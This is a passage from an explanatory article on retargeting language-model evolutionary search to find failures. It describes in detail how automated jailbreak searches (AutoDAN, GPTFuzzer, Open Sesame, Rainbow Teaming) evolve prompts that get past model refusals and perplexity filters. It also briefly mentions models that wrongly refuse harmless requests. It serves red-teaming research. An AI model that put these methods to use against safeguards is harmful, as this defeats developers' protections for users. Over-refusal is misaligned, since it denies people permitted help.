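# Retargeting language-model evolutionary search to find failures and attacks

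## What is language-model evolutionary search, and what does retargeting it mean?

Language-model evolutionary search is a method of automated trial and error. A language model writes variations on earlier attempts at a task, separate software scores each variation, and the next round starts from the best-scoring ones. Researchers built the method to find better solutions, such as faster programs or larger mathematical objects. Retargeting it means changing the scoring software to reward failures, so that the search finds those instead. Security researchers now use the retargeted search against AI models.

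### The loop

The items under search are *candidates*. A candidate can be a question, a prompt or a program. The search begins with a few seed candidates, often poor ones, and then repeats the same steps until the budget runs out. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the steps for a population $P_t$ at round $t$ as follows:

- Selection picks parents from the population: $M_t = S(P_t; F)$.
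- Variation turns the parents into offspring: $Q_t = V(M_t)$.
- Survival picks the next population from old and new candidates together: $P_{t+1} = E(P_t \cup Q_t; F)$.

$F$ is the rule that gives each candidate a number or a rank, called its *fitness*, and whatever computes $F$ is the *evaluator*. Selection and survival use $F$, but variation does not. Older evolutionary algorithms varied candidates blindly, for example by flipping a bit or splicing two halves together. Here a language model, called the *proposal model* (or the mutator in some papers), makes the changes. Its changes tend to be sensible because it can read the candidate it is changing.

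FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), is the usual starting point for this line of work. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. The system draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and shows them to a language model in order from worse to better. The model writes the next program in the series, and the evaluator runs it on test inputs. The system discards the program if it crashes, runs too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise stores it in the database with its score. To keep the whole population from converging on one mediocre idea, the system maintains several separate "islands" of programs. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a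 copy of a strong program from a surviving island. The runs used on the order of a million samples from a fast code model that had not been trained on the problems.

One of FunSearch's results was on the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest collection of vectors of length $n$, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line (in arithmetic modulo 3). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a program that builds such a collection with 512 vectors, more than anyone had managed before. The search evolved only a small function that gave each vector a priority. Fixed code around it added vectors in priority order whenever the rules allowed. The evaluator returned the size of the collection, or nothing if the collection broke the rules.

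AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is the successor to FunSearch. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolves one Python function of ten to twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files in any language, can pursue several scores at once, and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. AlphaEvolve also puts richer feedback into the proposal model's prompt, so the variation step does receive information about fitness. Otherwise the loop is the same. AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a scheduling rule for data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to the company's own figure in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google Cloud has offered the system as a generally available product since July 2026, according to an update to the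 launch notice by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

Software testers ran a similar loop years before language models could write code. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly corrupted inputs and logs the crashes. The coverage-guided fuzzers of the 2010s, of which American Fuzzy Lop is the best known, also keep any input that makes the program execute code it had not reached before, and mutate that input further. Random edits produce the candidates, and code coverage serves as the fitness measure. Language-model search replaces the random edits with proposals from a model that can handle meaning, which matters when the system being tested takes English as its input.

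### Pointing it at failure

Suppose someone wants a prompt that helps a small language model do arithmetic. The evaluator tests each of three candidate prompts on the same 20 sums.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Fitness if the evaluator scores accuracy | Fitness if it scores errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 15 of 20 | 75% | 25% |
| Third | 8 of 20 | 40% | 60% |

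If one prompt survives each round, the search keeps the second prompt under the accuracy evaluator and the third under the error evaluator. The two evaluators differ by one subtraction, and the rest of the code is the same. The runs diverge from the next round on because the proposal model is varying a different parent in each. After fifty rounds, one run holds good arithmetic prompts and the other holds prompts under which the model cannot add. *Retargeting* means redirecting a search to a new goal in this way, by changing its evaluator and as little else as possible.

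The proposal model doesn't have to know which run it is in. "Write something similar that scores better" is a complete instruction in both.

*The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) retargeted FunSearch in this way, to find inputs on which standard algorithms do badly. One problem it studied was bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few equal bins as possible. A popular rule, Best-Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) had used FunSearch to try to improve on rules like this. Their printed evaluator code returns minus the number of bins used, so fewer bins means higher fitness, and the starting rule in the same listing is in effect Best-Fit. Nikoleit and colleagues instead held Best-Fit fixed and evolved programs that output lists of items. Fitness was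 the number of bins Best-Fit needs, with the items in random order, divided by the number an optimal packing needs. The proposal model's prompt contained the code of an earlier program and a request for a similar one with a better score, but not the scoring function.

The highest ratio previously established for this random-order setting was 1.3. The search found a list of 14 items with a ratio of 1.497, and the researchers simplified it by hand into a pattern whose ratio approaches 1.5. A proof from 2014 rules out any ratio above 1.7. A small version of the simplified list has six items of about a sixth of a bin each and seven of about a seventh. Two bins are enough if the sixths fill one and the sevenths fill the other. But when the items arrive in random order, the first bin almost always gets a mixture of both sizes. No mixture of sixths and sevenths adds up to exactly one, so some space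 is wasted and Best-Fit has to open a third bin.

The language model contributed less to the bin-packing result than the headline suggests. Local search, which nudges the item sizes at random and usually keeps what helps, reached 1.478 without a language model, though its list of items had no visible pattern that anyone could generalise. By contrast, on another of the four problems, a test of a knapsack algorithm, local search reached 1.93 and FunSearch reached 646.92. The final bounds also needed people to simplify the evolved programs and prove results about them.

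Retargeting can take more than flipping the score. In the bin-packing case, deleting the minus sign from the 2023 evaluator would have produced packing rules that waste bins. To find out where a good rule fails, the researchers had to hold the rule fixed and vary its inputs, which required a new evaluator, a new kind of candidate and a new seed program. They left the selection and variation machinery unchanged. Flipping the score was enough in the sums example because the candidates were already inputs to the system being tested. Prompts are always such inputs, which is one reason searches over prompts are so easy to retarget.

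The same reversal works without any language model. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, used off-the-shelf numerical optimizers to look for inputs that make a solver slow. For a scheduling problem with 10 jobs and 5 machines, their worst case took a commercial solver 238.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the hardest of 100,000 random cases. They point out that tools for tuning solvers already run the same outer loop in the opposite direction, holding the inputs fixed and searching for settings that make the solver fast. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, also used running time as the measure, but searched for faster encryption code. They scored the code by its negative running time, so faster code scored higher.

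But numerical optimizers need candidates that can be written as lists of numbers, such as schedules. A persuasive paragraph can't be written as numbers in a way that lets small numerical changes produce readable text, so the proposal model makes the search practical for candidates like that.

### When the thing under test is a language model

The *target* is the model or system whose failures the search is meant to find. In the example above, the target was the model doing the sums, and in bin packing it was Best-Fit. *Red teaming* is attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its weaknesses. In language models, red teams most often look for *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

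Arithmetic answers are easy to score because a few lines of code can compare them with the correct ones. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a reply can agree to a forbidden request and then offer nothing of substance, or open with a refusal and comply further down, so something has to read the reply to tell whether the attack worked. Many of these searches use another language model, called a *judge*, to do this. A single run may therefore involve one model that writes candidates, one that is under attack and one that grades the results, though the same model can fill more than one of these roles.

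Researchers usually report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of stored candidates, that a judge counts as successful attacks. The rate depends heavily on what is counted as one trial. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. A researcher who counts single attempts will report 5%. Another, who allows 50 attempts per request and counts the request as broken if any of them works, will report about 92% for the same attack on the same model. A more lenient judge would raise both figures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that aren't comparable. A success rate is best read together with the judge and the number of attempts used to produce it.

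### What comes back from a failure search

The simplest result of the search is one failing input, such as the slow scheduling problem, which is hard for a particular solver. A developer can study that case and perhaps fix it.

Quality-diversity search aims to return a varied collection of results, each strong in a different way, instead of a single best one. Rainbow Teaming applied it to jailbreaks. Developers can learn more about how widely a model's weaknesses are spread from such a collection than from a search for the single best attack, which may keep finding the same weakness.

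A search can also return an algorithm that produces failing inputs. The evolved bin-packing programs generate bad inputs for one rule, and people could extend them to any size. An attack algorithm for language models is more ambitious, because its users hope to run it on targets that weren't used in the search. If a developer blocks one prompt, anyone who has the algorithm can still run it on the patched model to look for others.

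Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, count a search as evolutionary only if it has an evaluator, a population or archive of candidates, one or more language models that propose changes, and a procedure that selects which candidates feed the next generation. Genetic jailbreak searches such as AutoDAN meet that definition, with prompts in place of programs, and so does quality-diversity red teaming. AlphaEvolve meets it too, including where Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used it both to improve misuse detectors and to attack them. Work on discovering attack algorithms often uses a looser process, in which a coding agent reads the results so far, writes a new attack program, runs the evaluator and chooses what to try next. This process is more accurately called a "propose-and-score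 loop", because the agent may keep no population and no fixed rule determines which earlier attempt it must build on.

It is unclear how much the difference matters, but evidence from ordinary coding tasks suggests it may matter less than the biological vocabulary implies. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks, each 100 iterations long. The median winning program was only six edits away from its seed on mathematics problems and four on competitive programming. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. They also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary pipelines. Retargeting doesn't require a population. An agent that keeps only its latest attempt and that attempt's score can search for failures just as well, provided the score rewards them.

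## How does a genetic algorithm search for jailbreaks?

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary search that makes new candidates by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and then slightly altering the result (mutation). Several research groups used genetic algorithms to attack language models in 2023. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known of these attacks, is named after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of handwritten jailbreaks that users had shared online since 2022. It was designed to generate similar prompts automatically.

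Handwritten jailbreaks read like normal English, but they take effort to write and a model update can make them useless. GCG, the leading automatic attack of the time, used the target's gradients, which show how a change to each input token (a word or piece of a word) would shift the output. It produced gibberish, which a simple filter can reject by measuring perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Liu and colleagues wanted an automatic attack whose prompts would get past the filter.

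### AutoDAN step by step

AutoDAN starts with one handwritten jailbreak. A language model rewrites it to give a population of $N$ prompts with the same gist but different wording. AutoDAN then takes one forbidden request at a time and scores each prompt combined with that request.

The score doesn't depend on what the target actually replies. AutoDAN fixes a short opening that signals agreement and calculates how likely the target is to begin its reply that way. If the opening consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and $t_i$ is the full input containing prompt $i$, the fitness of the prompt is

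$$S_i = \log P(r_1, \dots, r_k \mid t_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(r_j \mid t_i, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and values closer to 0 are better. A forbidden request has no single correct answer, so the search uses the opening of a compliant answer as a stand-in target. Liu and colleagues took this measure from GCG and changed only the search method.

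In each round, a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, the prompts with the highest fitness, passes unchanged into the next one. This step is called elitism, and it means the best score never gets worse. To fill the remaining $N - \alpha N$ places, the algorithm draws parents at random, with these probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j}}$$

In a harmless example, the aim is to make a small model begin its answer to an arithmetic problem with a particular wrong number. Three prompts have fitness −1, −2 and −4. The exponentials of these values are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to about 0.522. Dividing each by the total gives selection probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. If 20 places are open, the first prompt will fill about 14 of them on average, the second about 5, and the third less than one.

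Fitness is the logarithm of a probability, and the formula's exponential undoes the logarithm, so 0.368 is the probability that the first prompt makes the model give the wrong number. AutoDAN therefore picks parents in proportion to their probability of producing the opening.

Ordinary code then swaps sentences between some of the chosen parents at several break points. The proposal model is a language model, used only to reword some of the offspring without changing their meaning.

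This plain version's score stopped improving. The full version adds a second search over individual words. It gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The search ends when the target's reply contains none of the phrases on a list of stock refusals, or when it reaches the round limit.

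### The same loop with a harmless goal

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evolved prompts for ordinary tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or summarising a dialogue. Its genetic version picks parents in proportion to their scores, $p_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$. AutoDAN uses the same rule, but its scores are based on probability instead of accuracy. Each round adds $N$ new prompts to the $N$ old ones and keeps the best $N$.

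| Component | EvoPrompt (genetic version) | AutoDAN | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A prompt in readable English | A prompt in readable English | No |
| Seed | Handwritten task prompts, plus some from a language model | A handwritten jailbreak, plus rewrites of it by a language model | In content; the procedure is similar |
| Variation | A language model combines two parents and mutates the result | Code swaps sentences and words; a language model rewrites | In detail |
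| Evaluator | Score on a development set of task examples | Probability that the target's reply opens with agreement | Yes |
| Output | The prompt that scores best on the task | The prompt most likely to get past a refusal | Yes, because the evaluator differs |

The similarity is in the design. Liu and colleagues started from handwritten jailbreaks and GCG's objective, and they needed their own seeds and evaluator.

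EvoPrompt's gains were mostly modest. With GPT-3.5 as the proposal model, the genetic version raised the average accuracy of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 76.3% on seven language-understanding datasets, compared with 71.1% for handwritten instructions and 73.8% for APE, an earlier automatic method. On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5 as the target, the genetic version beat a standard step-by-step prompt by 2.5 points on average and 15 at most. The 25% improvement in the paper's abstract came from a second version that uses a different evolutionary algorithm.

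In a side experiment by Guo and colleagues, the selection formula made little difference. When they picked parents at random instead of by score, the average over two tasks fell from 48.2 to 47.5. Presumably most of the selection came from the survival step, which still discarded the weaker half of the prompts in every round.

### Attacks that need only the target's text

AutoDAN needs the probability that the target assigns to a chosen piece of text, though it doesn't need gradients. Anyone running an open model can calculate this probability, but AutoDAN can't search directly against a chatbot that returns only its reply. EvoPrompt needs only the target's replies, because it can compare them with reference answers. An attacker has no reference answers, and two other groups found different substitutes for them.

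Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, scored each candidate by comparing the target model's reply with a text of the kind they wanted. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the fitness was the similarity of the two lists. The candidates were sequences of random tokens to append to a request. Mutation replaced one token with another at random, as in older genetic searches, and no language model proposed changes. The researchers wanted a single suffix that would work for many requests, so they scored each candidate on 50 requests drawn at random. A population of 10 over 100 generations therefore took 50,000 queries to the target, and a population of 30 took 150,000. The suffixes were gibberish, and Lapid and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter might detect them.

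*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) borrows the loop of American Fuzzy Lop, a coverage-guided software fuzzer. It replaces the program under test with the target model, and the seed files with 77 handwritten jailbreak templates from the internet. Each template has a slot for a question, so it can be reused with many questions. In each round, the system picks a template, has ChatGPT vary it (for instance by rephrasing it, shortening it or merging it with another), inserts a question and sends the result to the target. A judge then classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. The judge is a small model that Yu and colleagues trained on replies they had labelled by hand. Templates that succeed join the pool.

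GPTFuzzer has no counterpart to code coverage, which made the original fuzzer so effective, so it can't build on partial progress. It discards templates that nearly worked along with hopeless ones, whereas AutoDAN and Lapid and colleagues' method can distinguish the two using probabilities and similarity scores, respectively. GPTFuzzer's advantage is that it can run against any chatbot that returns text.

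### What the 2023 experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, against three open models of about seven billion parameters each. The percentages below are attack success rates. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. The last two columns give the rates when a perplexity filter screens prompts before they reach the target model.

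| Target | Handwritten DAN | GCG | AutoDAN | GCG with filter | AutoDAN with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 34% | 97% | 98% | 39% | 98% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 98% | 98% | 41% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2% | 45% | 61% | 0% | 61% |

On the two weaker models, AutoDAN was not meaningfully better than GCG until the filter was added. Without the filter, it found noticeably more jailbreaks only on Llama 2. Phrase matching is also a crude test of success. A similar rule agreed with the human label on only 71% of Yu and colleagues' labelled replies. When Liu and colleagues had a language model recheck whether the replies answered the request, AutoDAN still led on Llama 2, with 66% to GCG's 43%, but GCG was slightly ahead on Guanaco.

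They ran Llama 2 without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), and they report that the genetic algorithm performs poorly when the model has a robust one. This is a serious limitation because commercial chatbots normally have system prompts.

Prompts that AutoDAN evolved on Llama 2 succeeded 73% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 14% for GCG's strings, but prompts evolved on Vicuna succeeded only 6% of the time on Llama 2. AutoDAN also used transfer to attack GPT-3.5, a closed model. The Llama 2 prompts succeeded there 66% of the time, compared with 17% for GCG.

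The handwritten seed and the proposal model together added 29 percentage points to AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2, which reached 61%. A basic genetic algorithm that started from a plain instruction and mutated it by replacing words with synonyms reached 27%. Starting from the handwritten DAN prompt raised this to 42%, using a language model to rewrite the prompts raised it to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%. The time per request fell from 838 seconds to 715 because the search found a working prompt sooner.

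GPTFuzzer reports success rates of over 90% against both ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, even when the search started from templates that had failed. The Llama 2 result is much stronger evidence that the search works, because the handwritten templates did much worse on that model before any search. The best of them worked on only 20 of 100 test questions, and all 77 together worked on only 54. On ChatGPT, the best handwritten template already worked on 99 of the 100, which left almost no room for improvement. The paper also tests evolved templates on chatbots that had played no part in the search, and reports success rates of 61% on Bard, 90% on Claude 2 and 95% on PaLM 2.

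All of these targets date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The rates reflect that generation's weak safety training and are not estimates for current systems.

### What has changed since

According to the 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues, the field has kept the genetic algorithm's loop but changed its components. Some later jailbreak searches score each prompt on several criteria. Semantic Mirror Jailbreak, for example, rewards both success and closeness in meaning to the original request. LLM-Virus uses language models for more of the variation and aims to find prompts that transfer between target models.

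The candidates have changed more, and now include documents that mislead a model when it retrieves them and web content that diverts an AI agent when it opens the page. T-MAP, a search aimed at agents, scores a prompt by the sequence of tool calls it triggers, so it looks for failures in an agent's actions, not just its replies. EvoRefuse instead evolves harmless instructions that a model wrongly refuses. Dong and colleagues consider attacks on agents the least developed area, with persistent memory and interaction between agents still largely unexplored.

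The survey is cautious about how much of an attack's success to credit to evolution, because success also depends on how the attack represents candidates, how it defines fitness, how good the feedback is and how many queries it may use. Studies often change several of these at once, and the survey calls for controlled comparisons with other search methods that need only the target's outputs. For example, AutoDAN's figures separate the contributions of the seed, the rewriting and the word-level search, but every version keeps the evolutionary loop. AutoDAN lacks a comparison in which a language model rewrites the DAN prompt just as many times with no selection between rounds, and the experimenter then keeps whichever version works best. Without that comparison, AutoDAN's results show that the full method works, but not whether it needs the genetic part.

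### Why the population converges

AutoDAN looks for one working prompt per request, so the diversity of its population hardly matters. But a population selected by a single score tends to fill up with variations on one failure, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know all the ways a model can fail.

The selection formula shows how quickly this can happen if each of the three earlier prompts, with fitness −1, −2 and −4, founds a family whose members inherit its fitness exactly. In a large population that starts with equal numbers of each family and has no elitism, the first family makes up 70.5% after one round of selection, 88% after two and 95% after three. By then the third family is practically extinct. Its prompts might have exposed a completely different weakness, but the score doesn't measure such differences.

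Variation doesn't necessarily restore lost diversity. Crossover between close relatives swaps nearly identical sentences, so it produces little that is new. A proposal model that rewrites a prompt while preserving its meaning stays near the parent by design. A newly discovered kind of failure must also compete immediately with one that the search has refined over many rounds. For example, if a search for sums that a small model gets wrong first finds sums with carrying, its hundredth carrying sum will probably outscore its first crude attempt at a sum with negative numbers, and selection will discard the attempt.

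Yu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when choosing which template to vary next. A standard rule, known as UCB, gives each seed the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the search has picked it, $N$ is the total number of rounds and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected seeds. Say $c = 0.5$ and 100 rounds have passed. A seed with an average reward of 0.6 and 49 picks scores 0.81, while one with an average of 0.2 and only 3 picks scores 0.96 and gets the next turn. Yu and colleagues still worried that an early success would keep drawing the search back to the same line of descent. They arranged the templates as a family tree, reduced the reward for success the further down a line it occurred, and sometimes stopped partway down the tree to vary an ancestor instead.

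FunSearch's islands were also meant to keep a population varied. A third option is speciation, which groups similar candidates into species and chooses parents by species, so that an unusual candidate doesn't have to compete with the whole population. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested whether speciation helps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, was both the proposal model and the target. Fitness was the score that OpenAI's moderation system gave the target's reply for illicit content, reduced by 15% if the target refused. Each method had ten runs, and every run started from the same 50 prompts and stopped after 2,000 evaluations.

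They measured similarity either by comparing the prompts' embeddings or by entailment, which uses a model to predict whether each prompt implies the other. They also used two rules for forming species. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' fittest member. Under the chain rule, it joins if a series of close neighbours connects it to the others, even if the prompts at the two ends of the chain have little in common. The table gives medians at the end of the runs.

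| Method | Number of species | Mean fitness of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No species | – | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, leader rule | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chain rule | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, leader rule | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment, chain rule | 2 | 0.80 |

Ten runs are too few to establish that the chain rule is better, though its results in the fitness column look better. For both similarity measures, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rules includes zero.

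The diversity result is clearer and more discouraging, because the 50 best prompts grew more alike over the run under every method and neither rule consistently slowed this. The number of species was a poor guide to both fitness and diversity. The search that collapsed into two species tied for the highest fitness, and searches with many species didn't reliably have more varied top prompts.

The range of topics among the strongest prompts did differ. With embeddings and the chain rule, the 21 established species whose best prompt scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With entailment and the chain rule, 70 prompts outside any established species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single seed. An earlier test on 3,139 stored prompts had a similar result. The chain rule with entailment put 96% of the grouped prompts into one species, and 81% of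 all the grouped prompts didn't match their species' topic. With embeddings, under 2% didn't match.

Shelar and Desell could keep prompts on several topics in the population, but only with a similarity measure that happened to reflect topic, and even then the best prompts became more alike. With an archive, researchers don't have to rely on such a measure, because they choose in advance which differences between prompts matter and reserve a place for each.

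## How does quality-diversity search find many different failures?

Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each kind, and its user decides in advance what counts as a kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, define it with two functions. A fitness function $f$ scores each candidate $x$, as in any evolutionary search. A feature descriptor $d$ maps the candidate to a point $z$ in a space of features, such as its topic and its length. For every $z$, the search tries to find

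$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x)=z} f(x)$$

which is the fittest candidate among those with features $z$.

Restricting competition in this way protects unusual failures. If the search for sums that a small model gets wrong uses the type of sum as a feature, the first crude sum with a negative number no longer has to compete with polished sums that involve carrying. It survives because it is the best sum of its type so far, and the proposal model can then improve it.

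### MAP-Elites and its route to language models

Most of this work builds on MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It divides the feature space into a grid, called the archive, in which each cell has room for one candidate. It puts some random candidates into the grid and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Vary it.
3. Compute the new candidate's fitness and its features, which determine its cell.
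4. Store it if the cell is empty or the occupant is less fit, and otherwise discard it.

Only a better candidate with the same features can replace a cell's occupant, so the number of filled cells never falls. A variation on one cell's occupant often lands in another cell, and can lead the search into a region it hadn't reached.

Roboticists were among the early users of quality-diversity search. For example, a search that gives higher fitness to more successful ways of walking can build an archive of different ones, which gives a robot with a damaged leg some alternatives to try.

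*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a system that used the same method to look for failures in TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. The candidates were situations on the pitch, which MADRID sorted into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and further by the reference player that TiZero was compared with. Fitness was regret, roughly how much better the reference player would do than TiZero from the same situation. Regret is a better measure than losing because a hopeless situation, which both players would lose, scores zero. One weakness MADRID found involved the offside rule.

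QDAIF (2023) brought language models into quality-diversity search, using them to build an archive of varied creative writing. Rainbow Teaming (2024), by Samvelyan and colleagues at Meta, University College London and Oxford, combined this approach with MADRID's search for failures, so its archive stores prompts that make a model fail instead of texts that a model has written. Samvelyan and colleagues credit MADRID as their direct inspiration and name QDAIF as the closest earlier work with language models.

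### One iteration on trivia questions

Rainbow Teaming's trivia task illustrates the method with harmless failures. The search looks for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model from 2023, answers wrongly. The archive sorts questions by three features: ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length bands covering 24 to 96 characters, which gives 400 combinations. The search starts from 256 questions from TriviaQA, a public dataset.

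The final question in this example is one that the search really stored. The parent and the wordings in between are made up.

1. *Pick a parent.* The search draws one at random from the archive, say "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?", which sits in the cell for travel, "who" and 24 to 31 characters.
2. *Choose a cell.* The search picks a different combination for the new question, say arts and entertainment, "what" and 52 to 60 characters.
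3. *Vary.* The proposal model rewrites the question once for each feature. Changing the topic might give "Who commands the ship in Moby-Dick?", and changing the question word "What is the ship in Moby-Dick called?" Lengthening that gives "What was the name of the ship in the novel 'Moby-Dick'?"
4. *Filter near-copies.* Code compares the result with the parent using BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases that runs from 0 to 1, and discards anything too similar. The two questions have almost nothing in common, so this one passes.
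5. *Evaluate.* The target answers "USS Enterprise". A larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, answers "Pequod". A judge decides whether the question is factual and objective, and whether the larger model's answer is the better one. Both are true here.
6. *Replace or discard.* A question that passes takes the cell with a fitness of 1, whatever was there before. One that doesn't pass can enter only an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1, and the search otherwise discards it.

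In this task, the search checks only whether the cell is occupied. It doesn't compare the new question directly with the one already there, because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers to different questions is worse. The fitness of 0.1 lets a question that the target can answer serve as a parent until the search finds a better one.

Step 2 departs from MAP-Elites, which finds out a candidate's cell only after creating it. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first, and favour cells where the search has done badly. The probability of choosing cell $z$ is

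$$p(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t}$$

where $F(z)$ is the fitness stored there and $t$ is 0.1. (Their pseudocode leaves out the minus sign, which would send the search back to the cells it had already solved, but their comment on that line and their main text both give the intended direction.) If an empty cell counts as zero, it has a weight of 1. A cell with fitness 0.1 has a weight of 0.37, and a solved one has a weight of 0.00005. The search therefore spends almost no effort on solved cells while others remain open.

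Choosing the cell first also stops the proposal model from drifting towards the topics it tends to write about, and it removes the need for a classifier to sort the results. However, the search doesn't check that each question fits its cell. If the model was supposed to write a question about food and wrote one about farming, the question still goes into the food cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the search with a baseline that wrote every question from scratch. Each method had three runs of 1,000 iterations. Self-BLEU measures how much the stored questions overlap with one another, so a lower score is better.

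| Method | Mean fitness | Share of cells filled | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Questions from scratch | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A stored question has a fitness of either 1 or 0.1, so the averages imply that about 90% of Rainbow Teaming's questions defeated the target, compared with about 77% of the baseline's. The baseline had particular trouble filling the cells for short questions.

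These figures depend on the larger model being right. Fitness measures the judge's preference for the larger model's answer, so a question that both models answer equally badly counts as a failed attempt. Some of the successful questions are also poor. One asks where somebody first proposed a famous equation for gravitational pull. The target answered "Galileo", the larger model answered "Cambridge", and the question received the maximum score. "Galileo" is wrong because it isn't a place, but the question hardly has a clear answer.

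### From trivia to safety

The safety version of Rainbow Teaming looks for prompts that draw unsafe replies. The table shows what the researchers had to change.

| Component | Trivia | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Topic, question word, length | Category of harm, style of attack |
| Starting candidates | 256 questions from a dataset | Prompts that a language model writes from scratch |
| Choice of parent and cell | Random parent; weak cells favoured | The same |
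| Variation | One rewrite per feature | The same, with different instructions |
| Filter for near-copies | BLEU against the parent | The same |
| Evaluator | Judge compares the target's answer with a larger model's | Judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the occupant |
| Rule for replacement | A passing question takes the cell | The prompt with the more unsafe reply takes the cell |

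Retargeting left the search procedure unchanged but required a new evaluator, new features and new instructions for the proposal model, because all three describe what to search for. A cybersecurity version changed the same three parts again, and its automatic scores were higher than the scores human experts gave.

*DéjàQ* (2026) also uses MAP-Elites, but to evolve problems for training a language model, and looks for ones that are challenging but still solvable. The trivia search does not require solvability, since it gives the highest score to a question that the target can never answer.

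### The safety results of 2024

The safety archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspellings. Llama 2 70B was both the proposal model and the judge. The judge voted several times on each pair of replies, and the researchers swapped the order of the replies between votes because language models tend to favour the reply in a particular position.

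After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are averages over three runs, with GPT-4 judging what counted as unsafe. The targets are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so these results describe an older generation of models. The larger 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were also vulnerable, with success rates of 90% or more.

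A rate of 92% here means that the search found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 combinations, not that each attempt had a 92% chance of working. Each iteration processed a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run produced at least 32,000 candidates, an average of over 300 per combination.

As with AutoDAN, the system prompt made a large difference. An old Llama 2 system prompt that stressed safety cut the success rate from 92% to 51% when GPT-4 judged success, and from 95% to 74% when Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged it. Meta had already dropped this system prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

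The uncertainty in the scoring is larger than the gap between 92% and 98%. Four of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and they agreed with one another 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time. GPT-4 was about as reliable a judge as another person, though neither was very reliable on this task.

#### Does the archive help?

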